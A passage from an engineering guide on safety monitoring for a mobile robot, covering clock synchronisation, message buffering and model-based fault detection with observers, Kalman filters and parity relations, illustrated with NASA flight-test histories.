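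NASA's F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire aircraft also had three computers, and they ran their main loop every 20 ms, the same as the example robot. At set points in the program, each computer sent an electrical signal to the others, and they started the next part together. If a computer's signal did not arrive in time, the others treated that computer as failed. The skew was typically less than 10 µs. An acceleration signal changing at 90 g per second would change by only 0.0009 g in 10 µs.

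Synchronisation itself caused problems at first. In early tests, a computer sometimes lost the signal, or all three failed to synchronise when the power came on. The engineers had placed the synchronisation at a point in the program where the timing varied. After they corrected the software, the aircraft had no nuisance faults in flight apart from hardware problems. The record covers about 1,750 hours of flight and later analysis.

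This was not a controlled experiment, because the AFTI/F-16 also had a far more complicated control program than the F-8, and its designers developed it separately from many of the systems it had to work with. The F-8 also carried an experimental backup called REBUS, which had three unsynchronised channels but no anomalies in ground operation or in flight. REBUS was simple, each channel had its own sensors, and the channels exchanged no data. Regenie and colleagues conclude that synchronisation alone did not determine how many problems a system had, and that complexity could have a major effect. HiMAT, a complex remotely piloted aircraft with unsynchronised computers, also had timing trouble.

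The comparison shows how skew can make healthy signals look like faults, and the engineers traced seven failures to that cause. It doesn't prove that every unsynchronised system is unreliable. REBUS avoided the problem by exchanging nothing. A monitor that compares its own measurements with the controller's commands can't do that, but it can keep the exchange small. It also needs to handle mode changes carefully. If the robot has a lower speed limit near people and the monitor applies that limit 20 ms before the controller does, a properly driven robot will appear to be speeding. A message that announces the new limit should include the time when both machines will start using it.

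### Choosing a way to synchronise

Most networks synchronize clocks with one of two protocols, both based on the exchange of four time stamps. The Network Time Protocol (NTP) usually runs in software, where the operating system may delay sending a message after the program has read the clock. The Precision Time Protocol (PTP), defined in IEEE 1588, can use hardware time stamps, which the network card records as the message passes through. Ordinary cards do this with an error of at most 8 ns, according to Deshpande and colleagues. In a simulation in *Supporting Deterministic Traffic on Standard NICs* (2025), jitter in the time stamps increased PTP's error from 0.03 to 1.5 µs.

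Published figures for NTP's error vary widely. *Quantum Protocols for Time Synchronisation and Distribution* (2026) gives 1 to 10 ms over long distances. For a local network, *Distributed network of smartphone sensors* (2025) gives about 1 ms, but Elbakoury and Sharma (2026), in *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure*, give 10 to 100 µs. Network load and hardware quality could easily account for the difference, so a designer should measure the error on the actual robot. For PTP with suitable hardware, *Quantum Protocols* gives less than 10 ns on a local network, and Elbakoury and Sharma give 50 to 100 ns within a computer cluster.

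A shared trigger line can match readings from two sensors without comparing clocks. The robot's monitor could send a pulse along one wire every 20 ms. Each sensor would take a reading when the pulse arrived and label it with the pulse's number. Readings with the same number would then come from the same moment, however long their messages took to arrive.

| Method | Typical error | Robot's movement in that time at 2 m/s | Main drawback |
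|---|---|---|---|
| NTP over long distances | 1–10 ms | 2–20 mm | The two directions may have different delays |
| NTP on a local network | 0.01–1 ms | 0.02–2 mm | Software and queues add variable delays |
| PTP with hardware time stamps | 10–100 ns | Less than 0.001 mm | Needs suitable network cards, and suitable switches for the best accuracy |
| Shared trigger line | Under 10 µs on the F-8 | Less than 0.02 mm | Needs extra wiring, and one broken wire can affect every device |

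Satellite receivers can provide the time to within 40 to 100 ns, but they need a clear view of the sky, so they are of little use to indoor robots.

PTP is probably the best choice for the robot if its devices support it. A good NTP setup might meet the 1 ms target, but with little or no margin. The accuracy in the table depends on the switch. On a 100-megabit-per-second network, a full-sized packet of 1,500 bytes takes 0.12 ms to send. If a PTP message waits behind ten of them at the switch in one direction only, the delays differ by 1.2 ms and the offset is wrong by 0.6 ms. That error is thousands of times larger than the table's figure for PTP, though still within the robot's target.

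Some switches correct for queueing delay by measuring how long each PTP message waits and adding that time to the message. But when Deshpande and colleagues turned on this correction in one industrial switch, PTP messages took about a thousand times longer to pass through, and the switch's processor load rose to nearly 20%. They propose that switches just mark the messages that had to queue, so that the receiver can allow for the delay. In simulations with drifting clocks and up to seven switches, this reduced the clock error by about 85%.

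The time stamps on a controller's commands can be wrong even when its network card is accurate, if the program that stamps the data uses a different clock. *Breaking Precision Time* (2025) describes how, under Linux, a program called ptp4l synchronises the network card's clock and another, phc2sys, keeps the computer's system clock aligned with it. If phc2sys stops, the time stamps can drift away from the card's clock while the card still has the right time. The monitor should therefore check the time stamps in the commands themselves as well as PTP's reports.

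### Clock errors that nobody notices

A system can appear to work normally even when its clocks are wrong. *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (Sharma, Shah and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a system in which one server prepared each request for a large language model, another ran the model and a third processed the output. The researchers aligned the servers' clocks to within a millisecond, then added a fixed error to the time stamps from the server that ran the model.

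Clock errors of up to 3 ms caused no contradictions. At 5 ms, some messages appeared to arrive before the model's server had sent them. The experiment did not test 4 ms, so the limit for this system is between 3 and 5 ms. The model's outputs stayed correct and the servers ran at nearly the same speed throughout, so neither showed that anything was wrong. Two different messaging systems gave the same result.

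Sharma and colleagues explain that the order of two events is certain only if the clock error is smaller than the shortest real interval between them. In their system, the relevant interval was the few milliseconds a message took to reach the next server, rather than the hundreds of milliseconds the model spent computing.

The faster the messages, the more closely the clocks must agree. Elbakoury and Sharma, who were both part of the earlier team, calculated the effect of giving each clock a random error with a standard deviation of 500 µs. The difference between two such clocks has a standard deviation of 707 µs, so a message that takes 145 µs will appear to arrive before it was sent about 42% of the time. Many of their results are for hypothetical clusters, but they also tested five real machines synchronised with NTP, and about 45% of 100,000 messages appeared in the wrong order.

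If a command reaches the robot's monitor before the command's own time stamp, the monitor can tell that a clock is wrong. The absence of such contradictions is only weak evidence that the clocks agree. A 3 ms error went unnoticed in the language model experiment, and an error of that size would shift the robot's distance reading by 6 mm. If the controller's clock is behind the monitor's, commands just seem slow to arrive, and the monitor would have to check messages sent to the controller to find the contradiction.

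### When synchronisation fails

The synchronisation service can itself cause clock errors. In early runs, Sharma and colleagues corrected the clocks by hand, but automatic services then made them wrong again, sometimes by more than 600 ms. The robot can travel 1.2 m in that time, which is longer than its stopping distance from top speed.

Sudden jumps like this are easy to recognise. Clocks drifting apart at 20 parts per million separate by only 20 µs per second, so a jump of 10 ms between two exchanges cannot be ordinary drift. Someone may have reset a clock, or the network delays may have changed. The monitor should keep its previous estimate and treat the clock error as uncertain until further exchanges show which happened.

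If the exchanges stop altogether, the monitor can continue for a while on the last known offset and drift, but it needs an upper limit on the clock error that grows with time. For example, if the error was at most 0.5 ms when the exchanges stopped and the drift since then may be up to 20 parts per million, the limit reaches 1 ms after 25 seconds and 10 ms after about eight minutes.

The monitor then widens its tolerance by the signal's rate of change multiplied by the limit on clock error. If it normally accepts speed residuals of up to 0.06 m/s, three times the sensor noise, a possible clock error of 10 ms raises the tolerance to 0.08 m/s at full acceleration. At constant speed the tolerance stays at 0.06 m/s, so the monitor loses sensitivity only while the speed is changing. Engineers made a similar adjustment to the AFTI/F-16. For distance, the monitor should assume the obstacle is closer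 than measured, by up to 2 cm at top speed.

Elbakoury and Sharma propose attaching such a limit to every time stamp. PTP already provides the main clock's quality and the current offset, but it does not attach these to individual time stamps. In their design, the limit is normally 0.22 µs and rises to 15 µs while the network changes to a new main clock. If the limit exceeds about 655 µs, the software marks the time as unknown and stops using it to order events. These are mostly design values, but the approach would also suit a monitor with much less accurate clocks.

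The designers should decide in advance when the tolerance has become too wide to detect the faults that matter. On the robot, they might limit speed to below 0.5 m/s once the possible clock error reaches 10 ms, since the distance error is then at most 5 mm, and stop the robot if the clock error keeps growing. Some checks can continue without synchronisation. For instance, the monitor can detect that no command has arrived for 50 ms using only its own clock.

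An attacker can also disrupt synchronisation by delaying genuine messages. Encryption and digital signatures prevent only forgery. Jiang, Tan and Easwaran (2020) point out in *Resilience Bounds of Network Clock Synchronization with Fault Correction* that a compromised router can delay messages in one direction and so shift the estimated clock offset. NTP discards exchanges that take longer than one second, but that still allows an error of nearly half a second.

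A third clock makes such errors easier to find. Suppose measurements put the controller's clock 3 ms ahead of the monitor's, and the motor drive's 1 ms ahead of the controller's. The drive's clock should then be 4 ms ahead of the monitor's. If a direct exchange between the drive and the monitor gives 14 ms instead, at least one of the three measurements is wrong, although the monitor can't tell which. Jiang and colleagues prove that four devices, each exchanging messages with every other, are enough to identify and correct one faulty measurement. At least four clocks are also needed to tolerate one that gives arbitrary times to different devices. A robot that can safely stop may need only three, because its monitor can stop it as soon as the measurements disagree.

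## Buffering late, missing and out-of-order data

Even with well-aligned clocks, the monitor cannot compare a speed reading with a command that has not arrived yet. It therefore holds incoming messages in a memory buffer until it has all the data for one instant. The buffer's depth is how long the monitor waits. A longer wait leaves fewer readings missing, but it also means the monitor is checking an older position of the robot.

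### Why the slowest messages matter

Jitter makes message delay hard to predict. Some messages never arrive, and others arrive out of order, for instance when the network loses a message and resends it after the next one has gone through. While a message is missing, the monitor can't distinguish a late message from a lost one.

The average delay is a poor guide to how long the monitor should wait for a reading. If 99 readings take 2 ms each to arrive and the hundredth takes 45 ms, the average is about 2.4 ms. A monitor that waited twice that long would still miss one reading in a hundred, or one every two seconds at 50 readings a second.

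Late messages also tend to come in groups, because a full queue at the switch delays every message behind it. If 1% of messages were late at random, two in a row would be late about once every 200 seconds, but on a congested network this happens far more often.

In *Timing estimation in distributed sensor and control systems with central processing*, Nilsson and Händel (2013) model a delay as a slowly changing trend plus a random part. Because the trend changes, a buffer depth chosen on a quiet network may be too short on a busy one. Engineers should measure delays under the heaviest traffic they expect, and the monitor should keep recording them afterwards.

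### How the buffer works

The monitor carries out the first two steps whenever a message arrives and the others once per 20 ms cycle:

1. Correct the message's time stamp for the clock offset, and discard the message if it is a duplicate or too old to use.
2. Insert the reading into its sensor's list in order of time stamp, whatever the order of arrival.
3. Subtract the buffer depth from the current time to get a target instant.
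4. For each sensor, find the readings just before and just after the target and interpolate between them. For the command, take the one in force at the target, since a command applies until the next one replaces it.
5. If a value is missing, mark it as missing.
6. Release the speed, distance and command as one set, with the target as its time stamp, and delete data that is no longer needed.

Interpolation lets the monitor combine sensors that run at different rates. Suppose the distance sensor took only 25 readings a second and measured 1.00 m at 100 ms and 0.92 m at 140 ms. The interpolated distance at 120 ms, halfway between them, is 0.96 m. Even at full acceleration, linear interpolation between the two readings is off by at most 0.4 mm.

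But the monitor can't calculate the distance at 120 ms until the reading from 140 ms arrives, so interpolation adds 20 ms to the wait. For a LiDAR with a 100 ms sweep, it could add up to 100 ms, so predicting forward from the last reading is better. The robot in the example needs neither method if both its sensors take a reading at the start of every 20 ms cycle, because the monitor can use those instants as its targets.

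Some programs fill a gap by repeating the last value, but this can create a fault or hide one. If the robot is accelerating at 2 m/s², a repeated speed reading is 0.04 m/s too low after one cycle. If the sensor has died, the repeated value looks like a steady speed.

### Choosing the depth

Suppose the robot's network is busy, with 99% of messages arriving within 20 ms and 99.9% within 45 ms.

| Buffer depth | Readings missed | Average time between misses, per sensor | Robot's movement during the wait at 2 m/s |
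|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 1% | 2 s | 4 cm |
| 45 ms | 0.1% | 20 s | 9 cm |

The longer wait cuts missed readings to a tenth but adds 5 cm of travel. Complete sets are harder to get than single readings because each set needs a speed, a distance and a command. If the three are late independently, the monitor will have an incomplete set about every 0.7 seconds with the 20 ms buffer and every 7 seconds with the 45 ms buffer. It can't stop the robot for every incomplete set with either buffer.

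The 20 ms buffer is probably the better choice, because one missing distance reading does little harm. The monitor can take the previous distance and subtract how far the robot has travelled since. The robot's speed changes by at most 0.04 m/s in one cycle, so for a stationary obstacle this adds an error of at most 0.4 mm. The 45 ms buffer would delay every reading by another 25 ms, including the one that first shows a person stepping out of a doorway. The monitor can allow for the robot's movement during that delay, but not for an obstacle it hasn't yet detected.

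### Acting at once and correcting later

The monitor can instead use each reading as soon as it arrives and correct its estimate when a late one turns up. To do this, it stores the estimates, commands and readings from the last few cycles. When a late reading arrives, the monitor goes back to the estimate for the reading's timestamp, adds the reading, and recalculates every cycle since.

Suppose the robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s, and the monitor has predicted a distance of 1.50 m for a certain instant. Two cycles later, a reading of 1.46 m arrives for that instant. If the monitor gives the prediction and the reading equal weight, the corrected distance for that instant is 1.48 m. (The next section covers the Kalman filter, one way to calculate the weights.) The robot has moved 8 cm since then, so the monitor's current estimate changes from 1.42 m to 1.40 m. If the monitor had treated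 the late reading as a new one, it would have averaged 1.42 m and 1.46 m and put the wall at 1.44 m, which is 4 cm too far away.

When newer readings have already arrived, the monitor also has to reapply them. If each newer reading is weighted equally with the prediction, it halves the effect of the late reading. The 2 cm correction shrinks to 1 cm after one newer reading and to 5 mm after two.

| | Waiting 45 ms | Acting at once and correcting later |
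|---|---|---|
| Latest estimate | Nearly always complete, but 45 ms old | Current, but partly a prediction until late readings arrive |
| Estimate of a past instant | Leaves out readings more than 45 ms late | The same as if every reading had come on time, if the stored history goes back far enough |
| Memory | A few readings per sensor | The readings plus past estimates, their uncertainty and commands |
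| Computing time | The same every cycle | Longer when readings are late |

Memory is not a problem for this robot, because ten eight-byte numbers for each of five cycles take up only 400 bytes. A monitor that stores camera images would need far more. Computing time needs more care, because a blocked queue may release several late readings at once. If five readings arrive together, late by one, two, three, four and five cycles, a monitor that handles them separately, oldest first, recalculates 15 cycles. Inserting all five before recalculating reduces this to five.

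A correction cannot undo a stop that the monitor has already triggered. The robot's monitor could therefore use both methods. It would check the stopping distance immediately, using its latest estimate, since a delay there could cause a collision. It would wait for the buffer before comparing measurements with predictions, so that fewer values are missing.

### How long the monitor can go without readings

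If readings stop, the monitor can keep predicting, but its predictions become less certain. The uncertainty grows slowly as long as the motors follow the commands. An initial speed error of 0.02 m/s adds only 2 mm of distance error in 100 ms.

The monitor can't rely on the motors following commands, because it also has to detect when they don't. The real acceleration could be anywhere between −2 and +2 m/s². If the monitor extrapolates at constant speed, then after *t* seconds its speed estimate could be off by up to 2*t* m/s and its distance estimate by up to *t*² metres, in addition to sensor errors.

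| Time without readings | Possible speed error | Possible distance error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.04 m/s | 0.4 mm |
| 100 ms | 0.2 m/s | 1 cm |
| 500 ms | 1 m/s | 25 cm |

The speed error matters more than the distance error because the stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. If the monitor predicts 1.8 m/s after 100 ms but the robot is moving at 2 m/s, the robot needs 1 m to stop instead of 81 cm. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s would reduce the gap by another 15 cm during those 100 ms.

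The monitor therefore needs a maximum data age, and 100 ms is reasonable for this robot. When the newest reading from either sensor is older than that, the monitor stops sending pulses to the motor drive, and the robot brakes. The monitor should calculate the age from the time stamp, because a reading that just arrived may have spent 200 ms in the sender's queue.

### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and queue limits

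A sequence number is a count that the sender attaches to each message. If the monitor receives numbers 41, 42 and 44, then 43 is late or lost. If it receives 42 twice, it can discard the second copy. The part of the program that takes the reading should assign the number. Otherwise, a program that keeps resending an old speed reading could give each copy a new number.

Sequence numbers can also help with sensors that don't provide time stamps. Nilsson and Händel point out that regular sampling gives much the same information as time stamps. If a sensor takes a reading every 20 ms, it takes reading 500 ten seconds after reading 0, apart from clock drift. The monitor still has to estimate when the sensor took reading 0, for example from the messages that arrived fastest.

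The robot's regular commands serve as heartbeats, which show that a program is still running. A controller that sends commands less often needs separate heartbeats. These should come from the control loop, because heartbeats sent by another part of the program can continue after the loop has frozen.

Heartbeats do not show that a program is doing the right thing. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes robot software with a supervisor that monitors heartbeats during each task. The paper gives the example of a gripper that closes on empty air while every layer of software reports success, so the system checks separately whether the task has succeeded.

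Every queue needs a size limit. A queue of 1,000 messages holds 20 seconds of speed readings, so a monitor that processed a full queue in order would be checking the robot's speed from 20 seconds ago. When a queue of sensor readings is full, the monitor should discard the oldest. It should also limit how many messages it handles per cycle, so that a flood of messages can't prevent it from checking the stopping distance.

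### Commands that arrive in batches

Some learned controllers are too slow to choose one action at a time. *VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take camera images and a written instruction and return a batch of future actions, called an action chunk. One call to the main model took about 232 ms, but the robot arm needed a new action every 100 ms. The arm therefore carried out several actions from each chunk before the model used a new image.

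Longer batches save computing time but make the robot slower to react. In simulated tasks, the main model succeeded 64.5% of the time when the robot used 10 actions from each batch, and 48.7% when it used 50. The average number of calls per attempt fell from about 20 to 5.

Pan and colleagues added a monitor that runs while the arm moves. It predicts how a numerical summary of the camera image should change after an action, then compares the prediction with the real change. If the difference is too large five times in a row, the system deletes the remaining actions and requests a new batch from the model. In simulation, this raised the success rate from 48.7% to 60.4%. The full method, which also steers the new batch towards a correction, reached 64.4%.

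The monitor's calculation took 27.57 ms at the 95th percentile, but the controller waited only 0.008 ms for it on average because the two ran in parallel. The detection delay is far longer, since five mismatches in a row span 400 ms from first to last at 10 actions a second.

None of the 500 measured calculations exceeded the arm's 100 ms limit. Pan and colleagues report identical times for the simulated tasks and the physical arm, so they may have compared a single set of measurements with the arm's limit. Also, 500 measurements are too few to rule out rare delays. At 95% confidence, the true rate of missed deadlines could be as high as 0.6%, or about one every 17 seconds.

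This monitor is also less independent than one on separate hardware should be. It uses the learned controller's own image-processing network, so an error in that network could affect both the controller and the monitor. The monitor takes 27 ms to produce a result, including 21 ms for the network, so on the example robot each result would take longer than a full 20 ms cycle.

If each action in a batch includes the time when the motor drive should carry it out, a separate monitor can predict the robot's motion over the whole batch and reject the batch before the robot leaves the recoverable set. A batch of 50 actions at 20 ms each lasts one second, during which the robot can travel 2 m, twice its stopping distance. The monitor therefore has to repeat the check every cycle in case an obstacle appears.

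A batch can also mask a crash, because the drive keeps executing stored actions after the controller's computer crashes. The monitor needs a heartbeat signal from that computer to detect the failure. At handover, the drive must delete all stored actions, or the robot might start moving again after it has braked.

### What went wrong on HiMAT

A pilot in a cockpit on the ground normally flew HiMAT, the NASA aircraft with timing trouble, by radio. The main control program ran on a ground computer, which sent commands to two computers on board. One of these also held a backup program that could fly the aircraft if the main system failed.

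Regenie and colleagues report that engineers found two message-handling faults before the first flight. In one, ground commands arrived so quickly that an onboard computer spent too long reading them and did not finish other critical tasks. The engineers fixed this by changing the hardware.

The other fault was in a counter that tracked how long a radio failure had lasted. The computer declared a failure when the count reached a set maximum. But the counter kept going until it overflowed to zero, which cleared the failure until the count reached the maximum again, so a permanent fault looked intermittent. If an eight-bit counter, which returns to zero after 255, rose 50 times a second and had a maximum of 10, the failure would show for 4.9 seconds and vanish for 0.2. The engineers corrected the software. A counter that stops at its maximum avoids this problem.

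In flight, some faults cleared before the engineer watching the display could notice them, so the team added a ground-side latch that kept them on the screen.

A timing problem remained hidden until the fifth flight, on 8 July 1980. According to NASA's book *Crash Course*, metal debris from a gasket disabled one of the two units that decoded radio commands. The backup program took over as intended, 50 nautical miles from base, but the landing gear did not come down when the pilot tried to land. He climbed away and tried again, and then an engineer in a chase aircraft tried too. With fuel running low, the pilot landed the aircraft on its belly at 185 knots. It slid for about a kilometre across a dry lakebed, but the damage was repairable.

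According to Regenie and colleagues, the decoder's failure changed how the onboard computer filtered radio signals, and the computer no longer accepted the sequence of commands that the gear needed. If the other decoder had failed, the filtering would have stayed the same and the problem might never have been found. NASA's book attributes the problem to inadequate testing of new software. Afterwards, the engineer in the chase aircraft had to hold the gear switch in each position for two seconds, which suggests that the commands had been changing too quickly for the altered filter.

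Over the whole programme, the two HiMAT aircraft switched to the backup program 24 times in about 11 hours of flight, or about once every 27 minutes (Kempel and Earls, 1988). Only the July flight ended with a landing on the backup program. The investigators recommended testing every switch-type radio command with one decoder disabled and then with both. On the example robot, engineers can disconnect each sensor and network cable in turn and check that the monitor can still stop the robot.

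## Generating residuals from a model

Once the buffer has released a speed, a distance and a command for the same instant, the monitor can use a model of the plant to calculate what the sensors should have read. Three standard methods generate a residual from such a model, and each can reveal a weak brake or a faulty sensor. None of them reveals a learned controller that drives a healthy robot into a wall, so the monitor also needs to check the controller's decisions.

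### A model with a place for faults

Control engineers describe a plant by its state, the set of numbers (for the robot, speed and distance) that, together with the commands, determines how it will move next. A linear model updates the state once per cycle:

```
x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k) + F f(k)
y(k)   = C x(k) + n(k) + G f(k)
```

In cycle *k*, *x* is the state, *u* the command and *y* the sensor readings. *w* represents disturbances such as an uneven floor, *n* represents sensor noise and *f* represents faults. The constant matrices *A*, *B* and *C* describe how the plant moves and what its sensors measure.

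*Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (Doostmohammadian, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) gives the model without its fault terms. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) explains how to choose *F* and *G*. For an actuator fault, *F* equals *B* and *G* is zero, so the fault acts like an extra command. For a sensor fault, *F* is zero and *G* adds the fault directly to the readings.

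On the robot, with its 20 ms cycle, the fault-free model is:

```
speed(k+1)    = speed(k) + 0.02 u(k)
distance(k+1) = distance(k) − 0.02 speed(k) − 0.0002 u(k)
```

If the brakes deliver 1 m/s² when the controller commands 2, the fault *f* is +1 m/s², and the predicted speed is wrong by 0.02 m/s after one step. When the robot isn't braking, *f* is zero. Weak brakes therefore don't affect any residual until the robot uses them, so ten minutes of steady driving provide no evidence about them.

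### Observers and their output error

An observer is a copy of the model that runs inside the monitor and corrects itself with each reading:

```
r(k)   = y(k) − C x̂(k)
x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k)
```

Here *x̂* is the estimated state, and the residual *r* is the observer's output error. The gain *L* sets how far each reading moves the estimate. Engineers need a model and a gain, but not the exact size of the noise.

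With a gain of zero, the observer does not use the readings and only adds up the commands, so even small errors in the model accumulate. A floor that slopes by 1% changes the robot's acceleration by about 0.1 m/s², so after ten seconds the predicted speed would be wrong by 1 m/s.

With a gain of 0.2 on the speed reading, the observer removes a fifth of its error each cycle. The slope produces a residual of only 0.01 m/s. The weak brakes add 0.02 m/s of error per cycle, so their residual levels off at 0.10 m/s, where the correction also removes 0.02 m/s per cycle.

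The same correction can hide a sensor fault. Suppose the speed sensor suddenly starts to read 0.10 m/s too high. The residual jumps to 0.10 m/s, but the observer then moves its estimate towards the false readings. Ten cycles later the residual is down to 0.01 m/s, although the sensor still reads 0.10 m/s too high. A lower gain would keep the residual visible for longer, but it would also let model errors build up.

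### The Kalman filter's innovation

A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates its gain from the expected size of the disturbances and the sensor noise. Its residual is called the innovation. The filter also calculates how large the innovation should normally be:

```
S = C P Cᵀ + R
```

*S* is the covariance of the innovation, or its variance if there is a single sensor. *P* is the covariance of the error in the predicted state, and *R* is the covariance of the sensor noise.

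The robot's speed sensor has a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s, so *R* is 0.0004. If disturbances change the speed at random by about 0.0045 m/s per cycle, the prediction error settles at a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s, and *P* is 0.0001. *S* is then 0.0005, which gives the innovation a standard deviation of 0.022 m/s. The gain is *P*/*S*, or 0.2, the same as in the last example.

After five cycles of weak braking the innovation averages 0.067 m/s, or 3.0 standard deviations. It levels off at 0.10 m/s, or 4.5.

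If the model and noise figures are correct, each innovation is also independent of the one before. This makes it much easier to choose a threshold for a given false-alarm rate, which the next section covers. However, the noise figures are often guesses. If the robot's speed sensor really had a standard deviation of 0.03 m/s, the innovations would be about 45% larger than the noise figures imply, and a healthy robot would cause many more false alarms.

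### Parity relations over a window

A parity relation compares readings and commands over a fixed window without keeping a running estimate. Its derivation starts by stacking the last few sets of readings into one column, *Y*, and the commands into another, *U*. Without noise or faults, the model gives

```
Y = O x(start) + H U
```

where *O* and *H* follow from *A*, *B* and *C*. The monitor doesn't know the exact state at the start of the window, so the designer chooses a row of weights, *P*, for which *P O* = 0 (this *P* has nothing to do with the Kalman filter's). Multiplying by *P* removes the unknown state and leaves a residual the monitor can calculate:

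```
r = P (Y − H U)
```

For the robot's speed, *O* is a column of ones, because a speed that nobody changes stays the same. Any weights that add up to zero will therefore work. With six readings, spanning five steps, the simplest choice is −1 for the oldest, +1 for the newest and 0 for the rest:

```
r = speed(k) − speed(k−5) − 0.02 × (sum of the five commands)
```

Suppose the robot is moving at 1.50 m/s and the controller commands full braking. Five steps later its speed should be 1.30 m/s, but with the weak brakes it is 1.40 m/s, so the residual is 0.10 m/s. Noise from two independent sensor readings gives the residual a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02, or 0.028 m/s. The fault therefore shifts the residual by about 3.5 standard deviations. After a single step the shift would be only 0.7 standard deviations, too small to tell from noise. Including the disturbances assumed for the Kalman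 filter would lower the five-step figure to 3.3.

The monitor can do better with weights of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, which in effect fit a straight line through all six readings. If sensor noise is the only source of error, the same fault then produces a residual of 4.2 standard deviations.

A parity relation needs no starting estimate or gain, but it cannot be computed if any reading it weights is missing. It is also insensitive to slow faults. If the speed sensor drifts by 0.01 m/s every second, the drift over a 100 ms window is only 0.001 m/s.

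The simplest parity relation compares two identical sensors, whose readings should differ only by noise. It needs no model of the robot's motion, but it requires a second sensor and cannot detect a weak brake. It is also easier to certify because, as Hu and Seiler point out, engineers can calculate the reliability of duplicated hardware from known component failure rates. When a model replaces the second sensor, reliability also depends on how well the detection algorithm works.

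### How the three react to the same fault

The table gives the average residual, in metres per second, for the two faults above. The Kalman filter has a gain of 0.2, and the parity relation uses the newest and oldest of six readings.

| Fault | Observer with zero gain | Kalman innovation | Parity relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak brakes, after 1 step | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| After 5 steps | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.10 |
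| After 25 steps | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Speed sensor 0.10 m/s too high, first wrong reading | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 readings later | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 25 readings later | 0.10 | Under 0.001 | 0 |

Despite their different names, the residuals all filter the same mismatch between readings and commands, each in a different way. According to *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026), a single formula covers every observer-based residual for a linear plant, and the designer chooses only the filter.

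The choice of observer still matters. Zhou and Zhu (2023), in *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection*, ran 5,000 simulations of a small linear system, with every method set to a false alarm rate of about 1%. After a constant fault appeared, a test that summed 11 successive Kalman filter innovations exceeded its threshold only 2.1% of the time, while the zero-gain observer's residual exceeded its threshold 79.6% of the time. The Kalman filter had adapted to the fault, much as the example observer adapted to the wrong speed sensor.

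The 2.1% understates the Kalman filter's performance for a monitor that stops the robot. The filter's innovation peaked as soon as the fault began, and the first alarm came after one sample on average, compared with about 13 for the zero-gain observer. Zhou and Zhu consider this early peak undesirable because the signal then falls while the fault remains. That fall is a problem for an operator who looks at the display a minute later, or for a monitor that waits for several alarms in a row, but not for a monitor that hands over control at the first alarm and does not hand it back.

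The ranking also depended on the fault. For an oscillating fault, the zero-gain observer's detection rate fell to 1.0%, no better than its false alarm rate, while a Kalman test over 2,001 samples reached 85.2%. Collecting 2,001 samples would take 40 seconds at the robot's 50 readings a second.

### Locating the fault

*Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) distinguishes detecting a fault from isolating it, which means finding where it is. One residual is rarely enough for isolation. If a robot's speed doesn't match its commands, either the brakes or the speed sensor could be at fault.

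Designers therefore build several residuals that each depend on different components. The robot's monitor can compare the speed with the commands, the change in distance with the measured speed, and the change in distance with the commands. Each component then has its own pattern:

| Fault | Speed against commands | Distance against speed | Distance against commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak brakes | Changes | No change | Changes |
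| Wrong speed reading | Changes | Changes | No change |
| Wrong distance reading | No change | Changes | Changes |

A person who steps in front of the robot produces the same pattern as a wrong distance reading, so the monitor must treat the new distance as real until there is evidence that it is wrong.

The comparison of distance with speed is the most trustworthy of the three, because it doesn't involve the motors, the load or the slope of the floor. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, turned this preference into an optimisation problem in which the designer looks for the residual least affected by worst-case model errors and noise.

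Isolation takes longer than detection on this robot. A speed sensor that reads 0.10 m/s too high takes one second to produce a 10 cm mismatch in distance, or 3.5 standard deviations. Comparing distance with commands is even slower for small faults, because the effect of a wrong acceleration on distance grows with the square of time. A healthy robot can stop from top speed in one second. The monitor should therefore hand over control when it detects a fault and leave isolation until the robot has stopped, when a technician can use the result to decide which part to check.

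Building a residual that gives the fault's size is harder still. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) proves that this requirement tightens the conditions under which a suitable residual exists. On the robot, the estimate is easy if the monitor has already traced the fault to the brakes, because a speed error of 0.10 m/s over 0.1 seconds means the deceleration is 1 m/s² too low.

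### Learned models of the plant

Where nobody can write accurate equations, a neural network can learn to predict the sensor readings from recorded data. In *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, Jung (2019) tried this on a simulation of two connected water tanks. He knew which quantities affected which others, but not the formulas. He built seven residuals from neural networks, gave each only the inputs relevant to its part of the system, and trained them entirely on fault-free data.

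When he simulated a leak in the first tank, two residuals changed clearly. The only parts of the model they shared were that tank's water balance and its outflow sensor, so the method narrowed the fault down to those two candidates, one of them correct. In a second test he partly blocked the other tank's outlet, and the method again left two candidates, including the correct one.

A third residual should also have changed during the leak but did not, probably because its network was too inaccurate. A monitor that took an unchanged residual as proof of health would have ruled out the leak. It would also have ruled out the outflow sensor, because two other unchanged residuals depended on that sensor, and no single fault would have remained as an explanation. Jung avoided this by using only the residuals that had changed.

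In *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems*, Cao, Niazi and colleagues (2023) found that a fault in one sensor can raise the residual of another, because their learned observer uses a network that combines all the sensors into one estimate. The largest residual therefore doesn't necessarily belong to the faulty sensor, so they look for a sudden jump in a sensor's residual instead. This works for abrupt faults, but a sensor that drifts slowly causes no jump. Their plant model also has no command input, so a robot's monitor would need an extended version.

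A learned model is valid only for conditions like those in its training data, as Jung also stresses. Suppose the model was trained on recordings of an empty robot, and the robot then carries a load that makes it 50% heavier. The same motor force now gives 1.33 m/s² instead of 2, and over five steps the predicted speed becomes 0.067 m/s too high, or 2.4 standard deviations of the parity residual. The monitor may report a weak motor when only the load has changed. A written model would have the same error if its mass were wrong, but an engineer can find the mass in the equations and correct it. The recordings must also be free of faults, or the network will learn the behavior of worn brakes as normal.

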